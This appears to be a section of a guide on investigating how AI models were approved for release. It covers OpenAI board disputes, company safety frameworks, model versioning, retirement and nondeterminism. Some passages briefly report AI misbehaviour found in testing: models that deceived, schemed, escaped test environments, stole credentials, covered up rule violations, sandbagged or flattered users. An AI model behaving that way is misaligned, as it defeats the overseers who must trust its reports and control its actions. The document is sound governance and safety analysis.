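In the winter of 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told its directors that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, later learned that the committee had approved only one. This account comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* (2026) relays a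 similar account from Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker. He says Toner asked for the documentation and found that the most controversial features had not been approved.

Both are journalists' accounts of what Toner found, and a lot depends on the exact wording of the papers she received. The board might have refused the other two features, postponed them or never seen them. Altman's statement would have been wrong in each case, but telling directors that a committee approved something it had refused is much worse than losing track of which items are pending. Toner's finding is also compatible with Microsoft's statement that the board reviewed GPT-4, because approving a model does not mean approving every feature later built on it.

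A missing approval can also have an innocent explanation, since a committee that keeps poor records might not have written it down. Lopatto (2026), who covered the later trial for The Verge, reported that Toner described the safety board's methods in her deposition as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Altman disputes or does not recall several of the events in The New Yorker's article, according to IBTimes UK, although it isn't clear whether this is one of them. Still, Toner asked for the document, which is what an investigator should do on hearing that a committee has approved something.

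A former OpenAI employee alleged that in 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4, then unreleased, in a version of its Bing search engine in India before the safety board had approved it. The New York Times published the allegation in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the test had happened. It then told the newspaper that Bing had run a small trial with an early version of the model that became GPT-4, that the safety board had not reviewed the trial beforehand, and that approval came later.

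That admission is the best evidence in any of the three disputes, because making it went against Microsoft's interests. It establishes that the test came before the review. It is less certain that the test broke a rule. Microsoft describes the rule as requiring a review before a "downstream deployment", and a trial with members of the public sounds like one, but the companies may have exempted small experiments. The 2022 text of the thresholds would probably settle the question.

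Microsoft's first denial may have been sincere. A spokesman can only repeat what colleagues say, and they may not have known which model was answering some of the queries in one country two years earlier. This episode could also easily disappear from a summary. An auditor who read only that the board had reviewed GPT-4 would find nothing wrong, because that statement is true but undated.

Responsibility is also unclear. The Office of Senator Warren referred to "OpenAI's safety board" and asked OpenAI about the test, but Microsoft ran the test and describes the board as joint. An investigator would need to know which company was responsible for bringing the test to the board, and whether anyone at OpenAI knew the test had started.

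### Murati's testimony about a legal clearance

The third dispute is about whether the rules required a review at all. It became public through a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, accused Altman and others of abandoning the company's charitable mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a recorded deposition that Sam Altman had told her the company's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). According to a secondhand summary of the testimony, AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review*, she checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's top lawyer, and found that his account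 did not match Altman's.

Murati's testimony is first-hand evidence of what Altman and Kwon each told her, but she had to infer whether Altman knew he was misreporting the advice. Altman might have misunderstood a conversation with Kwon, or Kwon might have given different answers to two slightly different questions. Whatever Kwon wrote at the time would be better evidence of his advice than Altman's or Murati's memory of it.

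A second account of the story relies on the same source, Murati. In autumn 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman, with a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". In his deposition, published as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever said that all the screenshots in that section came from Murati and that he had never spoken to Kwon about the matter. The lawyers questioning him identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. When asked whether it had gone through the DSB, he said he did not know. He also said he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed a review, though he thought at the time that he knew.

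An investigator who counted Murati's testimony and Sutskever's memo as two independent sources would therefore be counting Murati twice. The screenshots should be assessed separately from the heading above them, because they are documents from the time and the heading is an allegation by someone who wanted the board to dismiss Altman. Sutskever himself later called secondhand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation".

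Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further than either witness. He contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Molo asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume this was true. Schizer replied that a board cannot accept such conduct, even if the model turns out to be safe. His answer is expert opinion about how a board should behave and adds no evidence that the events took place.

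The claim that there was no review also conflicts with part of Murati's testimony. According to AI Directory, she said she made sure the model went through the safety board anyway. If so, the model was reviewed even if Altman misdescribed the legal advice. The DSB's papers from autumn 2023 should show whether and when the review took place.

Murati has a stake in the story because she now runs her own AI company. But *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that she also testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors to explain more fully why they were removing him. This makes it harder to dismiss her evidence as motivated by a grudge.

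Altman answered "I believe so" when Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He also denied having fostered a "toxic culture of lying", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. In March 2024, OpenAI had announced the results of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. OpenAI's summary said that the previous board removed Altman after a breakdown in trust and did not act out of concern about product safety. Altman's answers and OpenAI's summary are too general to show what Kwon advised or what Altman told Murati about that advice.

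KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury found for OpenAI and Altman and that Musk said he would appeal. Musk's claims concerned the company's charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't settle who was right about the safety board.

### Who decides under the current frameworks

Company frameworks now say more about who decides. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 gives the final decision to the chief executive or a designee, and the board can reverse it. The Safety Advisory Group makes its recommendation after reading two written reports, one on the model's capabilities and one on its safeguards. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so an investigator looking at a later release should first find out which version applied.

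At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether to approve a model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, is less specific about who decides. Once a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, its developers write a safety case, and an "appropriate governance function" must find it adequate before general release.

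| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Main written record |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Capability and safeguards reports, with a justification for accepting the risk |
| Anthropic | In-house experts and internal reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk report, internal feedback and the decision |
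| Google DeepMind | The teams that prepare the safety case | An "appropriate governance function" | Safety case |

In practice, these differences affect whom an investigator would interview. OpenAI and Anthropic both identify an officer who is accountable for the decision. At Google DeepMind, the investigator would first have to find out which body acted as the governance function for that model, and then who attended. As written, Anthropic's procedure seems the best of the three for reconstructing an approval, because the criticisms go to the same people who receive the decision. A determined approver could still keep the most awkward discussion out of the written feedback.

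These procedures would help less in a dispute like Murati's, because they produce records about models that enter the process, and the claim she described was that a model did not have to enter it. An exemption can be a single sentence in a chat, and it may be the only approval that mattered. A company could address this with fairly little effort by requiring a short written note for every exemption, naming who granted it and the rule they relied on. EU rules, which call for written reasons before the release of the most capable models, may encourage this.

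### Meta's chatbot standards

Sometimes the surviving record is the rule the approvers applied. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters published *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, offer false medical info*, based on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document ran to more than 200 pages and set out which chatbot replies Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's products. It listed engaging a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation as acceptable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards.

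Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about flirting with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies".

A written standard like this shows an investigator that a tester who marked a flirtatious reply as acceptable was doing the job correctly, and that the people to question are those who wrote and approved the rule. Without the standard, the investigator might suppose that the tester had been careless. The standard also shows that a chatbot could have passed every check against those passages in Meta's tests and still have been unfit for children.

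Stone's explanation is hard to reconcile with the list of departments that signed off, but the two don't strictly contradict each other, since people approve long documents without reading every example. The sign-off proves that those departments accepted responsibility for the standards as a whole. It is much weaker evidence that the chief ethicist read the passage about children and thought it acceptable. Earlier drafts and reviewers' comments would be the best way to find out. If a reviewer questioned the passage and someone kept it in, "erroneous" would be a poor description of what happened.

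### What missing minutes can imply

The Delaware courts, which hear many disputes about American companies, have considered how to interpret company records that should mention safety but don't. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose from a listeria outbreak in Blue Bell Creameries ice cream that killed three people in 2015. After using a legal right to inspect the company's records, a shareholder sued the directors for failing to oversee food safety.

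Managers had received several reports of contamination, but the board's minutes from the period contained no sign that anyone had passed these reports on, or that the directors regularly discussed food safety. The board had no food safety committee and no procedure that required managers to report on the subject. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead, holding that one could reasonably infer that the directors had made no good-faith effort to oversee the company's most important risk.

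The Court of Chancery, Delaware's main business court, reasoned similarly in the 2021 Boeing case, after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. Boeing had given the shareholders more than 630,000 pages of records. The court reasoned that if the board had been monitoring aircraft safety, those records should have contained clear evidence of it. Because they didn't, the court was willing to infer that the board had not done so.

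The Boeing records also served to check later explanations. David Calhoun, a director and later chief executive, told newspapers that the board met very quickly after the first crash, in October 2018. According to the court's opinion, the board's first call about the crash was more than three weeks after it happened, and attendance was optional.

These rulings are limited because both courts were deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's specific allegations are true and draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour. Both cases then settled, so neither produced a finding after trial that the directors had failed. The cases also concern general oversight. A board can oversee safety properly without approving each product, so its minutes may not mention a particular release.

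Silence in the minutes may only reflect poor note-taking. Lawyers often advise companies to keep minutes short, and a secretary may write "management gave an operational update" after an hour of argument about contamination. The strength of silence as evidence depends on how much the secretary usually records. Suppose the hospital committee's secretary normally records nine out of ten subjects discussed. Silence about the triage assistant's risks is then ten times as likely if nobody discussed them as if somebody did. If the secretary records only three in ten, silence is only about 1.4 times as likely, and the investigator learns very little from it.

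If the minutes of the approval meeting don't mention patient safety, the investigator should read the minutes of several other meetings before concluding that it wasn't discussed. If those minutes cover parking charges and objections to a new payroll system in detail, it is hard to believe that a serious discussion of patient safety was left out. Agendas, slides and emails sent the next morning can also help.

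A board's minutes can also lack an approval because nobody asked the board for one. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times. If she is right, the board's minutes from before the launch would be accurate in recording no approval. An investigator would have to look below board level to find out who approved the release.

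### What a refusal adds

An investigator can learn little about how strict a committee was from its approvals alone. If the hospital's committee approved every tool it considered, its approval of the triage assistant may have been a formality. If it had rejected a tool for writing discharge letters because two of 400 letters left out an allergy, the investigator would know roughly what the committee considered too dangerous, and could check whether it applied the same standard to the assistant.

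OpenAI provided a public example in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had shown more deception and more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

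If GPT-6.2 caused harm by exceeding its instructions, an investigator could compare its results with GPT-6.1's on the same tests. A clear improvement would support the view that OpenAI had a standard and followed it. If the results were nearly the same, the company would have to explain why it refused one model and released the other. It might have a good reason, such as a new safeguard outside the model, but it should have some record of that reason from before the release.

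The refusal is also evidence of how OpenAI's practice has changed. In spring 2025 the company used its deception tests mainly to track progress, and it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease. By September 2026, poor results in alignment tests could evidently stop a launch. OpenAI says its requirements have become stricter, so it would be unfair to judge the 2025 decision by the 2026 standard. For a fair comparison, an investigator needs refusals made under the same rules as the approval and at about the same time.

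A refusal can also have more than one cause. A company may be more willing to hold back a model that is expensive to run or will be replaced by a better one within weeks. It may then give safety as the reason, because safety was one of the reasons and sounds best. The same checks apply as for an approval, and the most useful evidence would be the test results, the date the decision-makers received them, and any messages about cost or timing from the same week.

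Outsiders rarely hear about refusals to approve a model. Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI committee that can halt a release, told the Associated Press that the committee can ask for a delay until certain safeguards are in place. He would not say whether it had ever done so, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). An investigator with the power to compel evidence should ask for the records of any such cases as well as the file on the model that caused harm. Those cases include releases that the committee delayed for a week or two and then allowed.

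## Identifying the version that was approved

The records identify the model by name, but one name often covers more than one system. Suppose the hospital's approval form lists the product as "Triage Assistant 2". The investigator has to find out what the supplier was running under that name on 5 February 2029, when the hospital approved it, and on 10 March 2030, when the patient came to harm. If the two systems differ, the hospital may have been using a system it never approved.

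### What makes it the same system

Identifying the version is rarely a problem in ordinary software security, because a warning about a flaw lists the affected versions and a published version doesn't change. But most organisations use a language model by sending requests to the supplier's computers, where the supplier can change the model at any time without changing its name. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) call a name stable, for a given period and set of users, if it always leads them to the same full configuration, meaning the checkpoint plus everything around it that shapes behaviour. They call a safety claim about an unstable name "unbound". The claim may be true of the system somebody tested, but nobody can later tell which system that was.

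The running system is the approved one if nothing has changed that could materially affect the behaviour the approvers relied on. Ristea and Mavroudis similarly count only components that may materially affect the behaviour under test. If every change counted, an approval would lapse whenever the supplier replaced a server.

On this definition, whether two systems are the same depends partly on why someone approved the first. A new instruction to keep answers short matters if the committee was relying on the assistant to give complete warnings, but not if it was only checking where the supplier stores patients' data. An investigator with no record of the committee's reasons will therefore have trouble deciding which changes were material.

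### Names, dates and checkpoints

A product name is the least precise label for a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models, called Sol, Terra and Luna. Even "GPT-5.6 Sol" became ambiguous within a month. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI put a new version of Sol into ChatGPT but kept the July version in Codex (its coding tool) and ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the update, distinguishes the versions by month, but a customer's meeting minutes probably wouldn't include the month.

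Software developers usually reach a model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, and they can often request a dated version. The name gpt-4o-2024-08-06 should always refer to the GPT-4o of that date, while plain gpt-4o is an alias, which the supplier can later point at a different version. Some of these changes have been large. OpenAI announced that on 4 January 2024 it would automatically switch applications using four GPT-3 model names it called "stable" to newer models.

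Ristea and Mavroudis tested how much of a model's setup stays the same under a dated name. OpenAI's older API returned a code with each answer, meant to identify the setup that produced it. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same prompt to six model names, with the same settings and from the same account, and collected 69,600 of these codes. Each of the four dated names returned between 37 and 163 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 18.8% of any name's answers.

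This is good evidence that a dated name does not fix the full configuration, but weak evidence that the models' behaviour changed, because OpenAI has not publicly explained exactly what the code represents, and many of the codes could stand for different hardware running identical parameters. Two of the dated versions of GPT-4o shared no codes with any other name in the test, so a customer who had saved the codes could still have ruled some versions out. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer API.

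A checkpoint identifies a model more precisely than a dated name does, because it is one particular set of model weights. But Ezell and colleagues note that a model may have a system prompt in the developer's app and none when customers use it through the API. A hospital that tries a model in the app and then buys API access is using the same checkpoint in a different system.

The system may also send some requests to another checkpoint. In September 2025, ChatGPT users who had selected GPT-4o found that a different model answered when they raised emotional or sensitive subjects, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said this was a safety measure. It may have been sensible, but an investigator relying on a record of the user's selection would identify the wrong model for the conversations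 most likely to end in harm.

### Does the old approval still cover it?

If a supplier keeps the triage assistant's parameters but adds one line to its system prompt, asking it to reassure anxious patients, the approval does not cover the new system, because reassurance could easily change the advice a patient with chest pain receives. Some of the supplier's own findings still apply. For example, if its testers established that the model can identify the symptoms of sepsis, it presumably still can. Prompt changes can also be improvements. Ezell and colleagues describe one from September 2024, when Anthropic instructed Claude 3.5 Sonnet to stop calling news from after its training "unverified". However, a change can be an improvement without having been approved.

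A replaced safety filter is harder to assess, because its effect on the approval depends on whether the tests included the filter. OpenAI says it ran its safety evaluations of GPT-5.6 without the filters and other safeguards that surround the model in use, to check the model's underlying behaviour, so replacing a filter doesn't affect those results. The hospital's 300 conversations were presumably with the finished product, so the filter may have caught several dangerous answers that the committee never saw. Once the supplier replaces that filter, the clean result no longer supports the approval. Even a stricter filter may not be safer in an emergency department, because if it blocks every message that mentions an overdose, it will block messages from patients who have taken one.

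Quantization changes a model's numerical format by rounding its parameters. This makes the model cheaper to run and leaves most answers much the same. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a study of how to catch suppliers who secretly swap models, treats rounding as one form of substitution. For the triage assistant, it would be reasonable to repeat the 300 conversations on the rounded version. If rounding has raised the rate of dangerous advice to one conversation in 100, the repeat has about a 95% chance of catching at least one case, but only about a 26% chance if the rate is one in 1,000. The old approval can therefore cover a rounded model if someone reruns the tests and the committee accepts the remaining risk.

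The most common case is probably a supplier updating a model without changing its name. On 10 February 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API, describing its answers as more measured in tone and clearer when people ask for advice. That is a material change for a hospital whose assistant gives advice, even if it is a good one, and the hospital has not decided to adopt the version the supplier released. A hospital can approve a range of changes in advance, such as corrections to spelling or opening hours, and require new tests for everything else. If it said nothing about updates, it is hard to argue that its committee approved a version that didn't yet exist.

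### Grok's system prompt in May 2025

The system prompt change that made Grok talk about "white genocide" is the clearest public example of a harmful configuration that had not gone through the approval process. xAI said in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports xAI's admission that its code review for prompt changes "was circumvented".

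If xAI's account is right, the company never approved this version of Grok, so there is no approval to explain. An investigator could test the account fairly easily, because the system that stores the prompt should show who changed it, when, and whether a second person had to agree. xAI did not name the person responsible, and calling an employee's change "unauthorized" is convenient for the company. Its admission about code review is more believable because it makes the company look careless.

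xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February 2025, as The Decoder (2025) points out. By May the company therefore knew that one person could alter what Grok told the public, and it kept Grok running with a review process that someone could still get around. Investigators can examine that earlier decision about controls, which may have left records in security tickets or in messages about what to fix after February.

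After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing website that keeps a dated history of changes. This gives outsiders a useful record of one component, provided the published text matches the text in use. The record also helps to distinguish tampering from policy. In July 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that xAI had changed the instructions so that Grok would assume viewpoints from the media were biased. It does make sense to ask who approved a change, and why, when the company made it itself.

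A published prompt covers only part of the system. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and the European Commission opened proceedings. Ristea and Mavroudis wrote in 2026 that it was still unclear which version had produced the images and which version xAI had deployed as the fix. Without knowing both versions, a regulator can't easily check whether the fix worked or find out who approved the faulty one.

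### When the tests ran on an earlier checkpoint

Developers often keep training a model while it is being tested, so some of the results approvers see may come from a version that no customer will ever use. OpenAI disclosed this when it released its o1 model in December 2024. *Scope of testing*, a page from the o1 system card, lists evaluations on two checkpoints, one "near-final" and one dated 5 December. OpenAI's staff decided that earlier test results still applied because the later training was incremental and had mainly improved how the model formatted answers and followed instructions.

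Investigators hope to find that kind of reasoning written down, but it is less reliable than it sounds, because small additions late in training can evidently change how a model treats people. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update less than five months later, and concluded that changes which had each looked beneficial may have combined to make the model flatter users.

Bad test results can also come from a version that the company did not release. Before the launch of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the outside evaluator Apollo Research tested an early snapshot, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised Anthropic against releasing it. Anthropic said it had since fixed the underlying problem and released a later version. According to hugobowne's *Overview* of the Claude Mythos Preview system card from April 2026, earlier versions of that model had escaped from test environments,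 stolen credentials and covered up rule violations.

Reporting such findings as though they described the released model would be unfair, but they are still relevant to the approval because the decision-makers learned from them what could go wrong. The investigator should ask whether anyone repeated the same tests on the final version, and whether the people who found the problem agreed that it was gone.

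Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, reports tests on several snapshots from different points in training and on the final release candidate. Some snapshots were "helpful-only", meaning they had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. In one check, researchers searched 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly on a test, and found no explicit cases. The transcripts came from two partly trained snapshots, a helpful-only snapshot and the final model. The result is reassuring about the training run as a whole, but judging the released model also requires knowing how many of the transcripts came from it.

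Testing a helpful-only model makes sense because if it can't help anyone build a biological weapon, the released model, which has the same knowledge but refuses more often, probably can't either. Results about a model's manner or judgement carry over less well. For example, if an early snapshot never flatters users, that is poor evidence that the final version won't after the developer has trained it further on users' ratings. The approvers should therefore have had a separate argument for why each important result from an older checkpoint applied to the released model. A general statement that the versions were similar isn't really enough.

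Published scores may also differ from the ones approvers saw. In the GPT-5.6 card, the comparison scores for older models come from the latest versions of those models, and OpenAI warns that they may differ slightly from the scores at launch. An investigator who wants the score that an older model's approvers saw has to go back to that model's own card, though it may have changed too. Six days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected the description of one test, which had given a limit of one million tokens (the units of text a model reads) when the budget was unlimited. Anthropic dated and explained the correction, but a copy saved on launch day would still contain the error.

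### What retirement takes away

The supplier eventually stops running the model. Users lose a tool they have learned to work with, and customers have to approve a replacement for the system they tested, often on the supplier's timetable. Investigators can no longer query the model themselves, and the replacement is a poor substitute. For example, OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna to customers still using the 2024 versions of GPT-4o, but GPT-6 Luna's behavior is not good evidence about why GPT-4o failed.

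OpenAI retired GPT-4o in stages. In August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back within days after users protested. In January 2026 it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). Campaigners replied that the figure was misleading because ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically and free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all. Business customers could keep using the model in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model*.

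API customers had longer, but each version had its own date. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 17 February 2026 for chatgpt-4o-latest and 23 October for the original version from May 2024. OpenAI plans to shut down the last two dated versions on 14 January 2027, along with any copies that customers have trained further on their own data. It gave three months' notice of that shutdown, although its policy is to give at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require less. "When did OpenAI retire GPT-4o?" therefore has at least five reasonable answers, and an investigator needs the one for the customer's own product and version.

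None of the three dated versions on that list is from 2025. The sycophantic update, perhaps the industry's best-known regretted release, lasted only a few days, and outsiders never had a dated name they could use to request it. They lost access to the model long before its official retirement.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic makes a firmer promise to keep the parameters of every publicly released model, and of models it uses significantly in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It will also write a report on each retired model, including an interview with the model about its development and use. The interview is poor evidence about an approval because the model wasn't present when the decision was made.

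Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the model, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the whole retirement process. Paying users can still talk to it. The Decoder notes that this was an exception and that Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for later models, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with their number.

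Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights is useful to investigators but has some gaps. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* relays the objection that the promise lasts only as long as the company does, and suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights. The promise also doesn't cover the partly trained snapshots on which some evaluations ran, unless Anthropic made significant use of them, and it gives outsiders no right of access.

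OpenAI does not promise in its retirement policy to keep a model's parameters, but it says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. In July 2026 a group of campaigners asked the company to release GPT-4o's parameters or, failing that, to promise publicly not to delete them. 量子位 reported that OpenAI had not replied by October. The company may well have kept the parameters anyway, since they take up little storage for a company of its size. An investigator should ask before assuming that a retired model no longer exists.

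### Kept parameters are not a working system

To get answers from a saved checkpoint, an investigator needs compatible software, suitable hardware, the right tokenizer, and the system prompt, filters and tools that went with it. If the triage assistant looked up medicines in a database, the investigator also needs the database as it was in March 2030, because a current copy might contain a warning that was added later.

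Suppliers retire the other parts of a deployment on separate schedules from the model. OpenAI's list of retirements for 2026 includes the Assistants API, which developers had built products on. Two services that matter more to an investigator were scheduled to close on 30 November 2026, one that stored customers' reusable prompts and one where customers ran and kept their evaluations. A hospital that had kept its system prompt and test results only in those services could have lost both while the model was still available.

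The supplier should therefore preserve the whole system in runnable form and test that it starts before the engineers who built it leave. Even a perfect copy may answer differently each time, so running it again may not reproduce the answer the patient received.

### A version manifest

A version manifest is a dated list of everything that made up the system. Its most important entries are cryptographic hashes, which are short strings of characters calculated from files. If anyone alters even one parameter in a file, its hash changes completely, and nobody can practically construct a second file with the same hash. Two people can therefore confirm that they have the same checkpoint by comparing hashes, without sharing the checkpoint itself.

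A mismatched hash doesn't always mean the parameters changed, because saving the same parameters in another file format produces a different hash. A hash also can't restore a deleted file, so the manifest should include the full text, as well as the hash, of anything people may need to read later, such as the system prompt.

For the triage assistant, a useful manifest might look like this:

| Entry | What to record | Who probably has it |
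|---|---|---|
| Model | Hashes of the checkpoint and tokenizer, and the numerical format | The company that trained the model |
| Instructions | Full text of the system prompt, with its hash | The supplier, and the hospital if it added its own |
| Filters, tools and other models | Version and settings of each, including the medicines database and any rule for switching models | The supplier |
| Dependencies | A lockfile, which lists the exact version of every piece of software involved, and the type of hardware | The supplier or its cloud host |
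| Sampling settings | The values in use, including any defaults | The supplier |
| Tests | The hashes of the system that the 300 conversations ran on, with the transcripts | The hospital |
| Dates | When each configuration went live and when it stopped, and the date of each approval | Both |

The entry for tests is easy to overlook and probably the most useful. If its hashes don't match those of the system that went live, somebody should have written down what changed and why the results still applied.

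The hospital can't calculate most of these hashes because it never holds the files. It has to trust the supplier, which may be renting the model from another company. Ristea and Mavroudis discuss a stronger arrangement, in which the model runs inside a protected area of the hardware that signs each answer with a key tied to the exact parameters and software. A customer could then check the signature without seeing the model. This depends on the provider setting it up honestly. Ristea and Mavroudis say that a commercial-scale version would take a lot of engineering and a key-management system that doesn't yet exist for AI.

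Checking from the outside is cheaper but less reliable. A hospital could send the same 50 questions every week and look for a change in the answers. Ristea and Mavroudis cite a method that can tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy using eight questions. Small changes within one version are much harder to notice. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* also describes how a dishonest supplier could recognise the test questions and answer them with the right model, and *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes output-only methods as having limited robustness. Most suppliers aren't trying to fool anyone, so the weekly questions are still worth sending to catch unannounced updates.

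Now suppose the supplier kept manifests for the triage assistant. The investigator compares the one for 5 February 2029 with the one for 10 March 2030. The checkpoint's hash is the same in both, but the system prompt's hash is different. In October 2029 the supplier added an instruction not to send patients to a doctor unnecessarily. All 300 test conversations used the older prompt, so the hospital's approval didn't cover the system that advised the patient. The investigator can now concentrate on who at the supplier approved the new instruction, and whether anyone told the hospital.

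The investigator can still compare the two lists after the supplier retires the model in June 2030, because the comparison doesn't require a running model. The investigator would need to run the model only to find out whether the new instruction had caused the bad advice, which would be possible only if the supplier had kept the checkpoint and everything else in the manifest.

If there are no manifests, the investigator has to work from other records that mention a version, such as the contract, invoices, release notes, model names saved with the assistant's answers, and emails about updates. These will rarely identify the full configuration, but they may show that it changed. An email from October 2029 announcing "improved responses" would be good reason to ask why nobody at the hospital ran the 300 conversations again.

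## What rerunning a nondeterministic model can show

Suppose the supplier kept everything needed to run the version of the triage assistant that advised the patient. The investigator enters the patient's messages from 10 March 2030 and gets sensible advice. That doesn't show that the patient got sensible advice, because language models are usually nondeterministic, meaning they can give different outputs for the same input. A dangerous answer on a second run wouldn't show that the hospital was wrong to approve the assistant, either. The value of a rerun depends on where the variation comes from and what the investigator is trying to prove.

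### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary. Software called a decoder then converts the scores into probabilities and usually picks the next token at random according to them. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, calculate that a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token continuations. One unusual choice early in an answer can change everything after it, because the model bases each token on all the previous ones.

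The temperature setting controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. The decoder divides each token's score by the temperature, then makes the token's probability proportional to *e* raised to the result. Suppose the assistant is telling a patient when to see a doctor, and the only candidates for the next word are "today", with a score of 2, and "tomorrow", with a score of 1. The assistant writes "today" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 88% of the time at 0.5. At zero, the decoder picks the token with the highest score, so the assistant should always write "today".

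The random numbers come from a formula that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. An investigator who has the original seed can repeat the original random choices if the scores are also the same. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy that investigates failures, recommends controlling the seed when re-creating an AI failure from preserved data, configurations and model files. This helps but is often not enough, because the scores can change too.

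A language model's token scores can change between runs because of rounding. Computers store the numbers used to calculate them with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions matters. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* includes an example in which adding the same eight numbers in different orders gives 102 different totals. Inside a language model the differences are tiny and usually have no effect. But when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one is higher, so the model can give a different answer even at a temperature of zero.

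The order of the additions depends partly on how busy the server is. Servers process requests from several users together in a batch, and their software splits up long sums differently for batches of different sizes. The patient's request may therefore go through slightly different arithmetic at noon than at 3 a.m., although the content of other users' messages does not affect it. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same result every time. This suggests that the main cause of the variation is not the unpredictable order in which the chip may finish its thousands of simultaneous calculations, as many engineers had thought. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested a model on 1,319 school mathematics problems and found that changing only how busy the server was changed the answer to 33 of them.

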